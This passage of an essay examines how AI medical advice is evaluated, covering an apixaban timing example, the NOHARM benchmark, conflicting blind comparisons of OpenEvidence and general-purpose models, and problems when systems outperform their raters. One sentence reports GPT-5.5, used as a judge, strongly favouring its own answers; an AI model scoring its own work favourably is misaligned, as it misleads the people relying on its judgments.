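In the apixaban case, the doctor can check the dose against the label in a minute but has no similar rule for deciding whether the woman should start now, six weeks after her bleed.

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose, as before, that her yearly risk of stroke is 5% without the drug and 2% with it, spread evenly over the year. Starting now instead of six weeks from now would lower her risk of a stroke in those six weeks by about 0.35 percentage points (3 × 6/52). It would also add some risk of another bleed. Suppose that this extra risk is 0.5 points if a healed ulcer caused the first bleed and 3 points if the source is still untreated. The better choice then depends on how many bleeds she would consider as bad as one stroke:

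| One stroke is as bad as | Largest extra bleeding risk worth accepting | If an ulcer has healed | If the source is untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bleed | 0.35 points | Wait | Wait |
| 3 bleeds | 1.0 point | Start now | Wait |
| 10 bleeds | 3.5 points | Start now | Start now |

All the risks in the table are invented, and no clinician would put the question to her so crudely. The table separates two gaps in the AI system's advice. One is the cause of the bleed, a fact her doctor may be able to find in an endoscopy report. The other is the number of bleeds in the first column, a preference that no trial or expert can supply. "Start now" is right in three of the six cells, and the AI system had no information about which cell applied to her.

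Asking her would not make the decision verifiable either, because people find such comparisons difficult and may change their answers after seeing a relative disabled by a stroke. But her doctor could then record the risks and preferences behind the decision, so colleagues could review the reasoning whatever happened to her.

### NOHARM: a panel rates 4,249 actions

When researchers lack a test or an outcome, they often ask a panel of experts to define good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, did this on a large scale, and have since extended their preprint to newer models. They built the benchmark as follows:

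1. Physicians prepared 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties.
2. Eight LLMs proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After merging similar ones, the team had 4,249.
3. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9, which gave 12,747 ratings. An average patient should receive an action rated 7 or more and should not receive one rated 3 or less.
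4. An LLM compared each system's written advice with the list. It counted a missing appropriate action as an error of omission and an inappropriate one as an error of commission.

The main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was better than none by this measure. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

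These figures describe potential harm, not actual injuries to patients. The grading was also strict, often counting an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

The raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, meaning that their three scores fell within a three-point range. Scores chosen at random would do that 19% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But a case entered the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations, and the reviewers made small changes or added missing details in 61% of cases. The 95.5% therefore comes from questions on which experts could already agree, and it doesn't suggest that a panel would agree on when to restart apixaban.

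The team also ran a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. They still scored below leading LLMs working alone, partly because they left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. When they used AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case.

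If the physicians had added every suggestion from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's. This result was calculated rather than observed. It also relies on a scoring system that rewards completeness, and a real patient may not benefit from a longer list of tests.

OpenEvidence (2026) drew a different conclusion from the study. In a press release, the company said readers should take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" but treated physicians' choice of tool as the more demanding measure. When free to use anything, physicians had used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other external AI chatbots combined in 19.8%. The company argued that physicians don't return to tools that fail them. This standard works only if physicians notice the failures, which they often can't do with treatment advice.

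### Two blind comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models scored higher on 500 exam questions and on 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general-purpose models scored 90.2% to 97.4% on the exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate.

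The more relevant part used 100 questions that physicians had actually asked an LLM. Three clinicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general-purpose models again scored higher than the specialised tools, which did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology, according to Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news report in a medical journal. The company made two main objections:

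- General-purpose models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers during training. This is a serious problem for the first two tests, and the paper's peer reviewers had raised it too. The researchers added the 100 real questions in response, so it is a much weaker objection to the clinicians' ratings.
- The researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence said they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required.

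UpToDate objected that the study lacked a "rigorous clinical reference standard" and that its sample was small and not reproducible. The researchers had released only examples of the 100 questions. The first objection applies to any study that scores advice by opinion, including the later study that soon contradicted these findings.

That second study was the preprint that OpenEvidence helped to organise. TechTarget reported that the company had not disclosed its role, but the preprint states that OpenEvidence ran the survey and identifies this as a limitation. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians choose between two answers to each question from their own specialty.

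| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Task | Score each answer separately | Choose the better of two answers |
| Highest rated | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 won about as often as they lost. Newer models can't fully explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. The source of the questions may explain some of it, because the best systems in each study were the kind doctors had originally sent the questions to.

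There are also reasons to be cautious about the ratings. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Those who did spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison. Two physicians who rated the same pair usually came within one point of each other on the five-point scale, but agreement beyond chance was modest, with a kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

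Physicians who saw the answers without their citations gave OpenEvidence its largest advantage, 38.8 points, on source quality. They could judge any guidelines mentioned in the text, but not whether the cited sources supported the answer. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may contain more correct information or just look more thorough.

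Replacing physicians with LLMs doesn't solve this. Feng and colleagues gave the same comparisons to three LLMs, which mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others quite differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which LLM judges barely agreed on absolute scores (an alpha of 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). LLMs are more reliable when experts have already decided what counts as right. In NOHARM, the LLM that matched advice to the rated list agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

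### When a system knows more than its raters

Even honest and careful ratings become harder to interpret as systems improve. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the rater is right 90% of the time, and the rater's errors are independent of the system's. The rater marks the system wrong whenever their answers differ.

| System's true accuracy | Score the rater gives it | Share of marked "errors" where the system was right |
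| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

If a rater is wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect system would score 90% against that rater's answers, while one that copied all the rater's mistakes would score 100%. Once the system is more accurate than the rater, most of its "errors" are the rater's own, so training the next version to remove them would make it worse.

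The scores still rank the four systems correctly, so ratings can remain useful for comparing systems even when they no longer measure accuracy. This depends on the systems' errors being independent of the raters' errors. If one system was trained on the textbooks the raters learned from and reproduces their outdated beliefs, it will rank too high.

Using more raters helps to a degree. The majority of three independent raters who are each right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time, but specialists with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. NOHARM's method also gives a system no credit for a good action that isn't on the list, however much it would help the patient.

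Raters can judge recommendations that go beyond their own knowledge if the system gives reasons they can check. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognise it once someone names it and a blood test confirms it. Researchers could therefore send disagreements back to the raters with the system's evidence, and follow up the cases that a later test can settle. No such test exists for the timing of apixaban, and persuasive reasons could move the raters towards the system's answer whether or not it is correct.

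### London's case for unexplained advice

When experts can't judge a recommendation, they may not need to. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have never had to know how every treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London holds that doctors should ask whether careful testing has shown an AI system to be accurate and reliable, and that insisting on an explanation could mean settling for a less accurate system. He would limit each system to the specific tasks for which it has passed such tests.

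A convincing explanation for a treatment can be a less reliable guide than a count of deaths. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are a sign of higher risk, so doctors once gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but a large trial in the 1980s found that more of the treated patients died.

London's argument works well for the electrocardiogram software. Nobody needs to see the pattern it detects if ultrasound scans repeatedly confirm its results. The argument helps much less with the other cases, because a track record requires outcomes that someone can measure. Lithium's effect can be measured as fewer episodes of illness, but a count of strokes and bleeds doesn't show whether treatment was right for a patient until someone decides how to weigh one against the other. The tools that doctors use most still lack the track record London asks for. Marzyeh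 Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that the evidence is insufficient to claim that any of them improves patients' outcomes.

A track record also requires the system to stay the same. The lithium that patients are prescribed is the same drug that was tested in trials, but developers update models, often before a trial of the old version is over. Even a single version can give different advice when the same case is worded differently. When Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice, the performance of every model they tested fell.

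An AI system can improve outcomes on average while giving some patients harmful advice. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, each for a different patient, and 900 lower the patient's risk of a serious event by two percentage points while 100 raise it by five. On average, the first group would have 18 fewer events and the second five more, a net reduction of 13. A large enough trial would correctly show that the system helps overall, even though 100 patients had received harmful advice.

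Drug trials report averages too, as a defender of London can point out, and ARISTOTLE didn't prove that apixaban would help any particular patient. But everyone in the apixaban group took the same drug under the same dosing rule. A trial of an LLM averages over thousands of different recommendations, so its result provides much less evidence about any one of them.

The average is still a reason to follow the system when the doctor knows nothing that distinguishes the 900 from the 100. In the apixaban case, the doctor can check the dose directly and correct it, however good the system's record is. A good record in patients with recent bleeds would help with the date, but it wouldn't show what caused this woman's bleed or which risk she would rather take.
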